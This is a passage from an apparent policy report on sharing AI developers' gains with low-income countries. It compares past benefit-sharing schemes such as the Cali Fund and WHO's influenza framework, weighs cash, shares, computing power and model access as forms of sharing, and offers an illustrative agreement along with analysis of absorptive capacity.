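The Giving Pledge is closer to what Anthropic's founders have promised. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010, and more than 250 signatories have promised at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The pledge isn't legally binding and doesn't favour poor countries. The most thorough study of compliance is *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), by the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank that campaigns against inequality. It found that, of the 22 American signatories who had died,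 eight had given away at least half their wealth. Among the original American signatories still alive, only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had done so. Thirty-two of the original group were still billionaires, and their combined wealth was almost four times what it had been in 2010.

The study may understate compliance, because public records miss some gifts and living signatories can still leave money in their wills. But it may also overstate how much has reached charities, because about 80 percent of the original group's giving went to private foundations, which can hold most of it for decades. Anthropic's founders could also technically keep their pledge by giving to private foundations, even if most of the money didn't reach charities for decades.

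### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund is the closest existing parallel to a windfall clause, because it asks companies for a fixed share of profit and directs most of the money to developing countries. The payment is for using digital sequence information, which is genetic data from plants, animals and microbes in online databases. A drug company can search these databases for a useful gene without visiting the country where the organism lives.

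Since 1993, the Convention on Biological Diversity has required companies to share the benefits of genetic resources with the countries that conserve them. In 2014, the Nagoya Protocol added rules on permission to collect physical samples. Neither treaty clearly covers genetic sequences that scientists have put online. Governments began discussing this gap in 2016 and created the Cali Fund at a summit in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024. The fund opened on 25 February 2025, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund launches in the margins of the resumed session* (2025).

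Under the agreement, large companies in industries such as drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology, agribusiness and technology "should" pay 1 percent of their profit or 0.1 percent of their revenue. Carbon Brief's *Revealed* explains that many African and Latin American countries wanted a binding rule but did not get one.

The choice between paying on profit and paying on revenue favours firms with the highest profit margins. The two rates cost the same when profit is 10 percent of revenue, but a firm that keeps half its revenue as profit can choose the revenue rate and pay only 0.2 percent of its profit. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*, citing the Guardian, reports an estimate by the research group Zero Carbon Analytics that the 15 largest drug companies would have contributed $756 million on their 2025 results. A flat 1 percent of their profit, which was about $161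 billion, would have come to $1.6 billion. The choice of rates may explain the difference.

Other estimates cover every industry. A 2026 London School of Economics study identified 21,690 potential contributors in 100 countries, who would owe about $3.65 billion a year at the suggested rates. Another estimate, which allows for uneven participation and different levels of use, is $929 million.

The fund has received almost none of this. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records one deposit in the fund's first year, $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a small British company. The deposit earned $7 in interest, the trustee charged a $10 fee, and the fund paid nothing out. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, was the first to pledge but had not paid when TierraViva's money arrived, according to Eco-Business' *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to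 raise billions for nature receives first donation*.

During the Yerevan summit in October 2026, the global biodiversity fund had received $7,085 from three companies, and two others had pledged another $3,571. By 10 November, it had received $10,588 from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments*. That is only $68 less than the October receipts and pledges combined. The fund is nearly empty mainly because large companies never pledged, rather than because companies broke their pledges.

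Companies and their critics give several reasons for this:

- Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. No country has passed a law that rewards payment.
- Companies fear paying twice. They want a certificate that national governments would accept as proof that they have met their obligations, but it is difficult to confirm how a company obtained every sequence it used.
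- The drug industry's international federation argues that the fund overlaps with existing laws and that not all medicines depend on digital sequences.
- Some companies want safeguards on how the fund will spend their money.

The concern about certificates is reasonable, and governments could have dealt with it before asking for payment. But it doesn't explain why a company would not make even a small contribution in the meantime. The simplest explanation is that companies would get nothing by paying that they don't already have. The three main sequence databases are free to use and have 34 million downloads a year, and users can remain anonymous. Only 16 percent of the sequences have a recorded country of origin, so most countries could not show that a company had used their genetic resources.

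Governments in Yerevan confirmed the 1 percent and 0.1 percent rates but left other rules for the next summit, according to *Cop17* in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would let the fund spend money before that summit only if it had collected $150 million, about 14,000 times what it had in November.

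The draft also has a temporary formula for dividing the money. Half would go to governments of developing countries and countries in transition from communism, and half to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Most of the money would be allocated according to a country's biodiversity, and only about 9.5 percent according to how low its income is. A low-income country with few rare species could therefore receive little even if every company paid.

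### Paying for virus samples

Some of the same drug companies do pay under the WHO's framework for pandemic influenza. Laboratories send influenza viruses to a WHO network, which passes them to vaccine manufacturers. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus after learning that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia expected that it couldn't afford such vaccines in a pandemic. Manufacturers needed fresh samples to keep their vaccines up to date, so Indonesia's refusal gave it bargaining power.

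Governments adopted the framework in May 2011, after four years of negotiation. Manufacturers that use the network together pay $28 million a year, about half the network's estimated cost, and WHO divides the bill according to their influenza sales. A company that receives virus samples with pandemic potential also signs a contract, in which a vaccine manufacturer can promise, for example, to donate at least 10 percent of its vaccine production in a pandemic or to reserve that much for WHO at an affordable price.

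Companies have paid most of the annual charge, although some have paid late. WHO publishes what each has contributed. Their promise to supply vaccines is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. In the 2009 pandemic, before the framework existed, donors promised WHO around 200 million doses, but WHO delivered 78 million, many of them after the worst had passed. A contract gives WHO a stronger claim to a share of production than donors' promises did, but a government facing an outbreak at home could still block exports, as India did with Covid-19 vaccines.

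The framework's bargaining power is also weakening because scientists can increasingly make a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence. A company that downloads the sequence from a public database may not need a sample or a contract. The Cali Fund was supposed to close the same gap.

The WHO pandemic agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, is meant to cover pathogens other than influenza, and their genetic sequences as well as samples. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO up to 20 percent of their production, at least half of it as a donation. But governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and the agreement cannot take effect without it, as Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute* (2026) reports.

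WHO member states missed the May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex and gave themselves another year. An eighth round of talks in September made little progress. After a ninth round, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed on 13 November that the aim was to finish by May 2027.

The negotiators disagree mainly about when companies should become bound. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries want users to sign contracts before they get access. Some propose a closed database for registered users. Wealthier countries want scientists everywhere to have fast and easy access. Their best example is January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus and companies began designing vaccines almost immediately. Developing countries also remember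 what followed, and Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told KBIA (*There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*, 2026) that they want "ironclad guarantees" of receiving the resulting products.

A closed database could delay a vaccine that everyone needs, including people in poor countries. But once a sequence is public, the country that supplied it has nothing left to bargain with. A possible compromise is to let anyone download the data but require manufacturers to sign a contract before they sell a product based on it. Governments would have to enforce that requirement in the countries where the manufacturers operate.

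### Revenue from the seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is the oldest of these attempts to share profits that nobody has yet earned. One part of it covers oil, gas and minerals on a country's continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from its coast. The country pays a share of production to the International Seabed Authority, which distributes it among the treaty's members, with particular regard to the poorest and landlocked. The rate depends on how long a site has been producing:

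- 0 percent for the first five years;
- 1 percent in the sixth year, rising by one percentage point a year;
- 7 percent from the twelfth year onward.

Payments on a site that produced $5 billion of oil a year for 20 years would total $4.2 billion, or 4.2 percent of its revenue. No payment is due for the first five years of production, which lets the operator recover some of its costs. A developing country that is a net importer of the resource is exempt. No country has yet made a payment. The first could come from Bay du Nord, an oil field that the Norwegian company Equinor plans to develop off Newfoundland, after five years of production.

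Another part of the convention covers minerals on the seabed beyond any country's control, which it calls the "common heritage of mankind". Mining companies would pay the International Seabed Authority, and all countries would share the proceeds. The original rules also required companies to transfer technology. Industrial countries objected, and in 1994 governments removed that requirement and other terms to persuade them to join, but the United States still did not. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, and a company with such a permit might not have to pay the Authority anything.

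The seabed rules therefore provide no evidence about whether anyone would pay. They do suggest that agreeing on terms before anyone knows who will profit does not make those terms final. Some governments renegotiated them long before there was any money to share, and the United States, the largest economy, did not join.

### Which features go with payment

The next table compares the promises on four features. "Assessed" means someone other than the donor works out how much it owes. "Automatic" means the amount becomes due without a new decision by the donor.

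| Promise | Voluntary or assessed? | Automatic or voted? | Does the donor get something it needs? | Can the public track payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% aid target | Voluntary | Voted, usually every year | Rarely | Yes |
| Climate finance | Voluntary | Voted | Partly: cooperation on emissions | Yes, but the definitions are in dispute |
| COVAX | Mostly voluntary for donors | Each government decides | Partly: fewer outbreaks abroad | Yes |
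| Giving Pledge | Voluntary | Each signatory decides | Only reputation | Poorly |
| Cali Fund | Voluntary, with suggested rates | Each company decides | No, the data are free | Yes |
| Influenza framework | Assessed | Automatic | Yes, virus samples | Yes |
| Pandemic annex | Undecided | Undecided | Yes, if access depends on a contract | Undecided |
| Seabed revenue | Assessed | Automatic | Yes, recognised rights to a site | Nothing to track yet |

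Public tracking does not seem to be enough to make donors pay. The Cali Fund has received little, even though its receipts are public to the dollar, and the OECD has published aid figures for decades. Tracking may still help when a promise has a clear sum and date. Climate finance more than doubled between 2013 and 2022, while campaigners compared each year's total with $100 billion. But the same pressure gave donors a reason to count loans generously.

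The influenza framework is the only one of these schemes that collects most of the money due to it every year. Its contributions are assessed, automatic and tied to something companies need. Generosity alone is less likely to explain the difference, because some of the same companies have behaved differently under the Cali Fund's rules. GSK and Sanofi both pay towards the influenza framework, but neither had paid into the Cali Fund by November 2026, although both support its goal.

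This comparison has a serious weakness. The influenza framework has all three features, so it is impossible to tell which matters most. Its entire annual charge is also only $28 million, while the 15 largest drug companies alone would owe the Cali Fund 27 times as much. Companies may be paying it because it is too small to fight over. The framework also deals with a few dozen manufacturers that WHO already knows, whereas the Cali Fund has to find more than 20,000 potential contributors.

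Eight cases, two of which have never required a payment, cannot establish a general rule, and well-known promises like these may be unusually ambitious. A less famous example, the Adaptation Fund, gives some support to automatic payment. Under the Kyoto Protocol, it received 2 percent of the carbon credits from most emission-cutting projects in developing countries. The UN issued the credits directly to the fund, so no company or parliament could withhold them, and the fund raised roughly $200 million by selling them. But the price of credits collapsed after 2011, and most of this income disappeared. Automatic payment did not protect the fund from falling prices, and a fund that holds AI shares would face the same risk.

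A high compliance rate is also a poor measure of how much a promise achieves. Even after the cuts, donor governments gave over 6,000 times as much aid in 2025 as the influenza framework collects in a year. Someone designing an AI pledge could make it easy to keep by asking for very little. The 0.7 percent target may have raised aid even in countries that never reached it, though it is hard to know what they would have given without it.

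### How AI developers differ

An AI developer can make an irrevocable gift of shares. Governments cannot commit future aid in the same way, because parliaments vote on aid every year and each can reverse what the last one did. The lesson from aid is therefore more discouraging for a promise of annual donations than for a completed transfer of shares.

There are also far fewer leading AI developers than potential contributors to the Cali Fund, so outsiders can watch each developer more closely and negotiate with them as a group. Landry's point about competitors applies to them too, but Anthropic set aside shares without waiting for its rivals. But a scheme with few donors depends heavily on each one. One government's decision caused three-quarters of the fall in aid in 2025, and one company's collapse or change of mind could do as much damage to AI pledges.

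Low-income countries have less to bargain with than Indonesia had in 2007, because AI companies have already collected most of the public text they want, much as drug companies have already downloaded the genetic sequences. These countries will have more influence if they negotiate before handing over anything valuable they still control, such as new data or permission to operate.

The drug companies' record also casts doubt on O'Keefe and colleagues' view that a firm would gain goodwill by signing a windfall clause. The 15 largest drug companies could have earned goodwill by paying less than half a percent of their profit into the Cali Fund, but none did. An AI developer may value goodwill more while it is still growing, but most payments under a windfall clause would come due later.

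Some AI developers could show how they behave now by paying into the Cali Fund. Technology companies that use genetic sequences are among those that "should" contribute, although governments have not settled what counts as "direct and indirect use". If Anthropic fell within the rules and chose the revenue rate, it would owe about $33 million for the first nine months of 2026. That is more than 3,000 times what the fund has received in total so far, and more than the influenza framework charges all its manufacturers in a year.

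## Deciding what to share and on what terms

A benefit-sharing agreement must specify what the donor transfers, who signs, what the recipient gives in return, who runs the arrangement and what ends it. Low-income countries can usually do little to improve a donor's first offer, yet a bad agreement can leave them dependent on a service that the donor may withdraw.

### Five things to share

The table splits money into cash and shares, and splits the resources for building AI into computing power and skills, because the costs and risks differ.

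| Form | Cost to the donor | Use to a low-income country | Security concern | Risk of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | The full amount | Buys anything, including things unrelated to AI | Low | Budgets come to rely on the next payment |
| Shares | Part of future profits, but no cash now | Dividends or sale proceeds, which grow if the company does | Low, unless the shares carry many votes | Low after the transfer, but the value depends on one company |
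| Computing power | High while chips are scarce | Small without engineers, data and electricity | High for large amounts, which could train dangerous models | High if the donor runs the data centre |
| Model access | Low for each extra user | Quick help for clinics, schools and offices that are online | Misuse, though a provider can monitor it | High for an online service, low for a downloaded model |
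| Training and technology transfer | Moderate, mostly staff time | Lets local people adapt and repair systems | Low for basic skills, higher for advanced methods | Low if the trained people stay |

The hardest trade-off concerns computing power and online models. A donor that supplies them from its own data centres can watch for misuse and cut off an offender. But the donor, or its government, can also threaten to cut off access to put pressure on the recipient. Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, so a country can keep using it without the donor's consent, but so can a criminal.

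*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on international AI policy, lists ways to adjust this balance. A donor could share a narrow model, such as one built for health care, instead of a general one. It could also offer a model one to three generations behind its best, filter the model's answers, or lend computing power that can run existing models but not train new ones. Many of these limits would do little harm to a low-income country. A rural clinic, for example, may be better off with an older model it can keep than with access to the newest one that it has to renew every month.

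*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that simply reserving AI chips for the Global South is probably not the best approach for now, though it may suit some countries. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) recommends that the least prepared countries start with a small amount of local computing power and rent the rest online. According to the report, the money would come from aid, philanthropy or the countries' own revenue, because private investors would earn too little.

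Developers can provide model access cheaply, and its value as a gift is easy to overstate. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at 17 percent of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. At that price, free access for 50,000 nurses and teachers would be worth $10.8 million a year, but providing it would probably cost the developer less. An agreement should therefore record the gift at the developer's cost.

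Training can keep benefiting a country after the agreement ends, but only if the people trained stay there. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India remained there in 2022. A donor could therefore pay for research jobs as well as courses. It could also license its technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggests patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together, as drug companies have done for some medicines.

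*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses a different model for technology transfer, the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property. TRIPS requires rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but it sets no amount, so a pledge that copied this wording would be hard to enforce.

The form of the gift also determines who has to sign. A developer can give away its own cash and shares, but its home government may refuse an export licence for chips or advanced models. Either that government should be a party to the contract, or the contract should specify what the developer pays if it cannot get a licence. Several recipient countries could also sign together. The Oxford Martin initiative recommends coalitions based on a shared need, such as skills or computing power, and a coalition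 could bargain harder than one small government.

### The Oxford framework and readiness

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a paper from the same Oxford initiative, want countries to share AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three pillars:

- Redistribution of economic gains gives countries a share of the money that AI earns elsewhere.
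- Technology transfer and capacity-building help them to use AI and adapt it themselves.
- Non-proliferation keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading along with the useful ones.

Non-proliferation limits the technology a donor can safely transfer, but it hardly limits the money. If a government failed to secure a data centre, a developer would have a good reason to withhold its most powerful model but no comparable reason to stop paying dividends.

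Adan and colleagues also include prerequisites for readiness among "Global Majority" states, roughly the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Two members of the group, Wiaterek and Snoeij, had earlier named the main obstacles as gaps in education, inadequate infrastructure, technical limitations and uncertain regulation (*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, 2025). The United Nations report describes five tiers of readiness, which a contract could use more easily.

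| Tier | Typical situation | What the country needs next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: nascent | Few experts, unreliable electricity and internet, usually no AI strategy | Basic skills, data and computing power, and a national AI centre |
| 1: experimenters | Early trials in health, schools or farming, with basic computing in universities or ministries | More computing power and a few priority uses |
| 2: ready | A national data centre or similar, some start-ups | Larger facilities and money for start-ups |
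| 3: enabled | Widespread use in business and public services | The ability to train large models |
| 4: developers | Companies that build leading models | Open research and foreign partnerships |

A national AI strategy is one marker of progress in this scheme. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had none, compared with 59 percent of all UN members. But a strategy is weak evidence of readiness, because consultants can write one quickly and many governments that have one have no clear plan to carry it out. A donor would learn more by checking how many hours a day the proposed site has electricity and who would maintain the equipment.

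Readiness conditions could also shut out the countries that need help most. Donors should apply them only to things that would go to waste without them, such as large amounts of computing power. They should not require a country to have trained staff before they pay for training.

### Trading benefits for restraint

The Oxford framework is mainly about fairness, whereas *Sharing the AI Windfall* is about how the United States could offer benefits to other governments in exchange for limits on how they develop AI. The benefits would be money, monitored access to advanced models, military protection or a seat in important discussions. The post's precedent is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War and gained allies and markets.

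The post describes two possible deals. In the first, countries that adopt safety rules and help stop dangerous capabilities from spreading receive benefits that offset the cost of regulation. This follows *Chips for Peace*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, who also led the work on the windfall clause. In the second, the United States offers benefits in order to protect its lead in AI, so that American developers can slow down and do more safety work. It might give a rival defensive AI tools in return for a credible promise to stop certain high-risk projects, and give Taiwan money and protection in return for secure supplies.

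Ordinary benefits may not be enough to win some concessions. *Sharing the AI Windfall* therefore distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing, such as allowing monitored use of an American model, leaves the balance of power between the two sides roughly as it was. Power sharing changes that balance, for example by allowing unmonitored use of the best model or giving the other side a real say in how the United States uses it. China might not stop its most advanced AI work in exchange for benefits alone, because it would fear that the United States would later break the deal and keep the technology. The distinction is blurry, since a huge gift that the United States could not take back would also shift power.

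A gift equal to a tenth of a low-income country's economy could transform its budget while barely changing its power relative to the United States, so the United States has little strategic reason to withhold it. But the United States also has little strategic reason to give, because a country without an advanced AI programme can't offer to stop one in return. A low-income country could offer only smaller things, such as adopting common safety rules or preventing smugglers from re-exporting chips. Strategic sharing would probably send most of the benefits to richer countries with data centres, chip factories or AI programmes of their own.

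Any deal also depends on whether the other government believes the United States will keep its promises. The post suggests starting with small, reversible steps, letting outsiders check compliance, and placing assets in escrow with a third party. According to the post, these measures may still fail if AI makes one country so powerful that it can break its promises with few consequences.

### The nuclear bargain

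Both proposals resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. Almost every country has joined, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. The offer of technology is only part of the explanation, along with alliances and the cost of a weapons programme.

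Most low-income countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons that they could not have built anyway, and very few have nuclear power. They have gained more from modest technical help, such as support for cancer treatment. Dennis and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation projects as a precedent for training people in AI. The nuclear record therefore gives poor countries reason to expect useful training from an AI bargain, but not a large transfer of wealth.

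Two failures of nuclear cooperation are relevant to AI agreements. In 1974, India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea did join, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty lets a member leave at three months' notice and does not require it to return what it has received. American supply agreements usually add a right to demand nuclear material back. An AI agreement could include the same right for chips, but engineers would keep what they had learned, and a government that returned a model could secretly keep a copy.

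AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Large collections of chips are easier to find, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify customers' computing jobs to detect attempts to train high-risk models. The nuclear comparison therefore fits computing power much better than downloadable models.

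The Oxford framework has one advantage over the nuclear treaty in that it includes money. Redistribution could continue during a dispute over technology if the contract keeps the two separate. In the American proposal, money is one of the rewards for restraint, so a dispute would put the money at risk too.

### The UN's proposed fund

Public bodies have suggested sharing without a security bargain. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund in his speech at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and support for local AI industries in developing countries. An advisory body had recommended such a fund in 2024, and Guterres suggested in his 2025 report that it start with between $1 billion and $3 billion.

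The fund would begin with countries in tier 0 and some in tier 1, and aim to move a group of them up a tier in two to four years. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipient representatives would run it, and independent experts would assess the projects. Contributions and decisions would be public, and the fund would close once it had met its goals. A low-income country would have more say in this fund than in a company's own, although the report does not specify how many votes recipients would have.

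In his speech, as printed in the Daily Tribune (2026), Guterres described $3 billion as "less than one percent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". That is true only of companies with more than $300 billion in revenue. For Anthropic, $3 billion would be more than 4 percent of annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The sum is still small for the task, since it would come to about $4 per person even if low-income countries received all of it.

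No donor appears to have paid into the fund or pledged a specific sum. Guterres is asking for about 350 times what donors had given a separate UN fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund, by the end of 2025. That fund had received $8.58 million, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026).

The 2025 report suggests two less familiar ways to raise money:

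- Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, they would need $2 trillion in transactions to raise $1 billion. The report points to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments imposed that charge on passengers, while the technology companies could decline to pay.
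- Donors could make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and a public bank could sell bonds against them, so that the money is available at once. Bonds of this kind nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, in their first five years.

The bond model could help turn a developer's promise of future payments into money that a poor country can use now. It would not work if the developer could revoke the pledge, because investors would have no assurance of repayment.

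### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

The summit's declaration commits nobody to pay for anything. Ninety countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development endorsed it (AI Impact Summit, 2026). They "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary and non-binding framework for wider access to AI resources. They use much the same words for several other voluntary efforts, including a collection of successful AI uses that other countries can copy and a set of principles for retraining workers. The declaration does not mention Guterres's fund.

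Before the summit, the Oxford Martin initiative had urged India to include a commitment to downloadable models, culturally representative data and responsible licensing. The final declaration describes open-source applications as useful "where appropriate". This weaker language may have made it easier for the United States and China to sign. Few of the countries then classed as low-income endorsed the declaration. Gambia, Mozambique and Rwanda were among those that did.

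The declaration might still help by bringing governments together and spreading tools that already work, but a recipient cannot budget for it or complain that a donor has broken it. Making the text binding would not by itself change that. The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has an article on sharing the benefits of AI, but that article only requires governments to "collaborate in good-faith".

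### Whether sharing entrenches dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that benefit sharing is on course to strengthen the countries that already lead in AI. The United States and China compete for influence, and poorer countries have to choose between them as suppliers. A free AI service can then win allies as foreign aid does, but with more lasting effects, because few other countries could supply a replacement. They add that the word "sharing" can disguise dependence, and that talk of "benefits" leaves out what poorer countries contributed to the profits. In their view, earlier promises to share benefits from genetic resources and outer space did little to change who held power.

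Supporters of sharing reply that exclusion also leaves a country dependent. A government that receives no shared resources will probably still buy foreign AI, on whatever terms the seller offers. A write-up of an event by Duke Deep Tech, a university programme, argues that countries need computing power to build and oversee AI, and that being "included in the conversation" is not enough. Shared computing could protect their independence, but only under transparent and legitimate rules.

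Several proposals would make it harder for providers to threaten to withdraw what they share. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, want the G7 to create enforceable guarantees of lasting access to computing power, data, models and platforms. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines an international "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would bring advanced AI to groups that AI developers serve poorly. Countries would then depend on an institution instead of a single company, which would be an improvement only if they had real influence over the institution.

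The critics are most persuasive about online models and rented computing power, and less so about a completed gift of shares or a model that a country has downloaded. But money does not remove the problem entirely. Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for development at UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab, notes that redistribution relies on powerful donors continuing to share. She also worries that people will have less political power if the economy needs their labour less. A government that depends on foreign payments might have less reason to listen to its citizens.

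Wiaterek and Snoeij would rather see poorer countries bargain than wait for gifts. They suggest India as a leader, because AI companies want access to its enormous market. Most low-income countries have no such market, and India may use its influence mainly for itself. India would help them only if it negotiated an agreement that other countries could join.

### AI built for development

Klinova argues in an essay for the Windfall Trust that wider access and redistributed money would not be enough, because AI companies build what rich customers will pay for. Even a system that is extremely good at discovering drugs might never be used on diseases found mainly in poor countries, just as drug companies have long neglected them. If AI remains good at some tasks and bad at others, nobody may develop the abilities that poor countries need most. Many people in these countries work in small informal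 businesses, and today's language models seem unlikely to make those businesses much more productive.

She therefore proposes "pro-development AI", which people in lower-income countries would help to design and own. Each project would start from a problem instead of a technology, and would often produce a narrow tool. It would also need its own tests. A tool for market traders might be judged by how much more they earn, since a standard AI benchmark would reveal little about whether it helps them.

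Leading speech recognition systems make errors on less than 6 percent of English speech but more than 60 percent of Yoruba, a West African language, according to Gates Foundation figures in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). Free access to such a system would be of little use to a farmer who speaks only Yoruba. The same article cites an estimate that less than 1 percent of AI investment goes to social impact.

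Narrow tools are also easier to share safely, since a model that recognises speech or identifies crop disease is little help to someone planning a cyberattack. But local teams need data, money and people to maintain a tool after the trial ends, and a later general model may outperform it. Klinova's own example is DISHA, a UN partnership that connects researchers with humanitarian organisations. Its partners have learned how to work together, but she does not report how many people it has helped.

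A donor can reduce the risk of paying for a useless tool by making an advance market commitment, one of the options that Dennis and colleagues list. The donor promises to pay for a product that does not exist yet if it meets a set standard. For example, a developer could promise $20 million for a speech system that makes errors on less than 10 percent of speech in a neglected language, as tested by users in the country where the language is spoken.

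### A model term sheet (illustration)

The following terms are an invented example involving an AI developer and a tier 0 country of 20 million people. The country's economy would be about $17 billion at the average output per person for low-income countries. The $1 billion gift of shares is about half of what the country would get if Anthropic's fund divided its shares equally among everyone in low-income countries.

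| Term | Illustrative provision |
|---|---|
| Parties | The developer, the country's government and an independent trustee. The developer's home government confirms which exports it will allow. |
| Shares | The developer irrevocably transfers $1 billion of shares to the trustee, who may sell them to spread the risk. |
| Cash | The trustee pays out at least 5 percent of the fund's value each year, initially $50 million, to the budget or directly to households. |
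| Model access | 50,000 nurses, teachers and officials get free access, worth $10.8 million a year at early 2025 prices, with reserved capacity. |
| Training and local tools | The developer pays $10 million a year for courses, research jobs and tools in local languages. Local institutions own the tools and data. |
| Computing power | The developer provides $5 million a year in online computing, for running and adapting existing models. |
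| Readiness | Shares, cash and training have no readiness condition. Computing power starts once a named local team can use it and the site has reliable electricity and internet. |
| What the country gives | It publishes what it receives, admits auditors and acts against misuse. It need not buy the developer's products, hand over data or support its home government in negotiations. |
| Governance | A board of seven has three members from the government, two from user groups, one independent expert and one from the developer. No member has a veto, and the board publishes its decisions. |
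| Breach by the country | An independent panel may suspend model access or computing power after proven misuse. Cash payments continue unless someone has stolen or diverted the money. |
| Withdrawal by the developer | The developer gives 24 months' notice before ending a service and leaves behind a downloadable model that can do the same work. If it cannot get an export licence, it pays the service's value in cash. |
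| Disputes | Arbitrators in a third country decide, and the developer pays both sides' reasonable costs. |
| End | Services end after ten years, with a review in year eight. Leaving the low-income group does not end the agreement, and the country keeps the fund. |

Once fully running, the package would provide about $76 million a year, or just under $4 per person. A country of this size would receive about $1.2 billion in aid at the 2022 ratio, so the package would add to aid but be far too small to replace it.

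The developer would probably resist giving 24 months' notice and having only one seat on the board. If the government had to concede something, it could start with the computing power, which it is least ready to use and could buy later. The irrevocable shares are worth holding out for, because they would still pay the country even if every other part of the agreement failed.

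## What governments in low-income countries can absorb

Absorptive capacity is the amount of outside money a country's institutions and economy can use before returns fall sharply or losses rise. It can change over time and depends on what the money is spent on. A government that would waste an extra billion dollars this year may be able to spend it well in five years, and buying vaccines takes less planning than building a power grid.

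Governments' capacity to absorb money matters more as payments grow. The table compares some possible yearly payments with the combined output of low-income countries, which was about $643 billion in 2025.

| Yearly payment to low-income countries | Amount | Share of their output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $3.7 billion | 0.6% |
| Estimated current aid | $45 billion | 7% |
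| The whole of Anthropic's fund at once | $74 billion | 12% |
| A tenth of the windfall payment from a developer earning 5% of gross world product | $96 billion | 15% |
| All of that windfall payment | $955 billion | 149% |

A payment of $3.7 billion would be small compared with the aid these countries already receive, and they have handled more aid relative to their output in the past, so a donor could not reasonably cite absorptive capacity to justify withholding it. But a tenth of the windfall payment would roughly triple the aid they receive.

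### What can run short

Absorptive capacity has four main parts, and a country may be strong in one and weak in another.

| Part | What happens when it runs short | Common measures | Weakness of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and procurement | Projects start late, cost too much or stand unused | Share of the budget spent, reviews of financial management | A ministry can spend its whole budget badly |
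| Skilled staff | Money waits for engineers, accountants and nurses | Vacancies, numbers of qualified staff | Unqualified people may fill the posts |
| Control of corruption | Officials or contractors take the money | Audits, surveys of perceived corruption | Most theft leaves no public record |
| The wider economy | Local prices rise and exporters shrink | Inflation, the real exchange rate | Both also move for other reasons |

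The real exchange rate compares a country's prices with its trading partners' prices, converted to the same currency. When it rises, the country's exports become more expensive for foreigners.

Donors often assess a government's planning and financial control using PEFA (Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability), which grades about 30 aspects of its finances from A to D. A government earns an A for total spending if its spending was within 5 percent of the budget in at least two of the last three years. The World Bank also scores countries from 1 to 6 on 16 aspects of policy and institutions, and uses the scores to divide its aid among them. Bank staff assign these scores, so they partly reflect a lender's opinion of its borrowers.

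National scores can hide large differences between ministries. A donor that wants to pay for clinics would learn more from the health ministry's last three procurement audits than from a score for the whole government. The donor should also check whether the ministry can pay for nurses and medicines once the clinics are built.

### Whether aid works only under good policy
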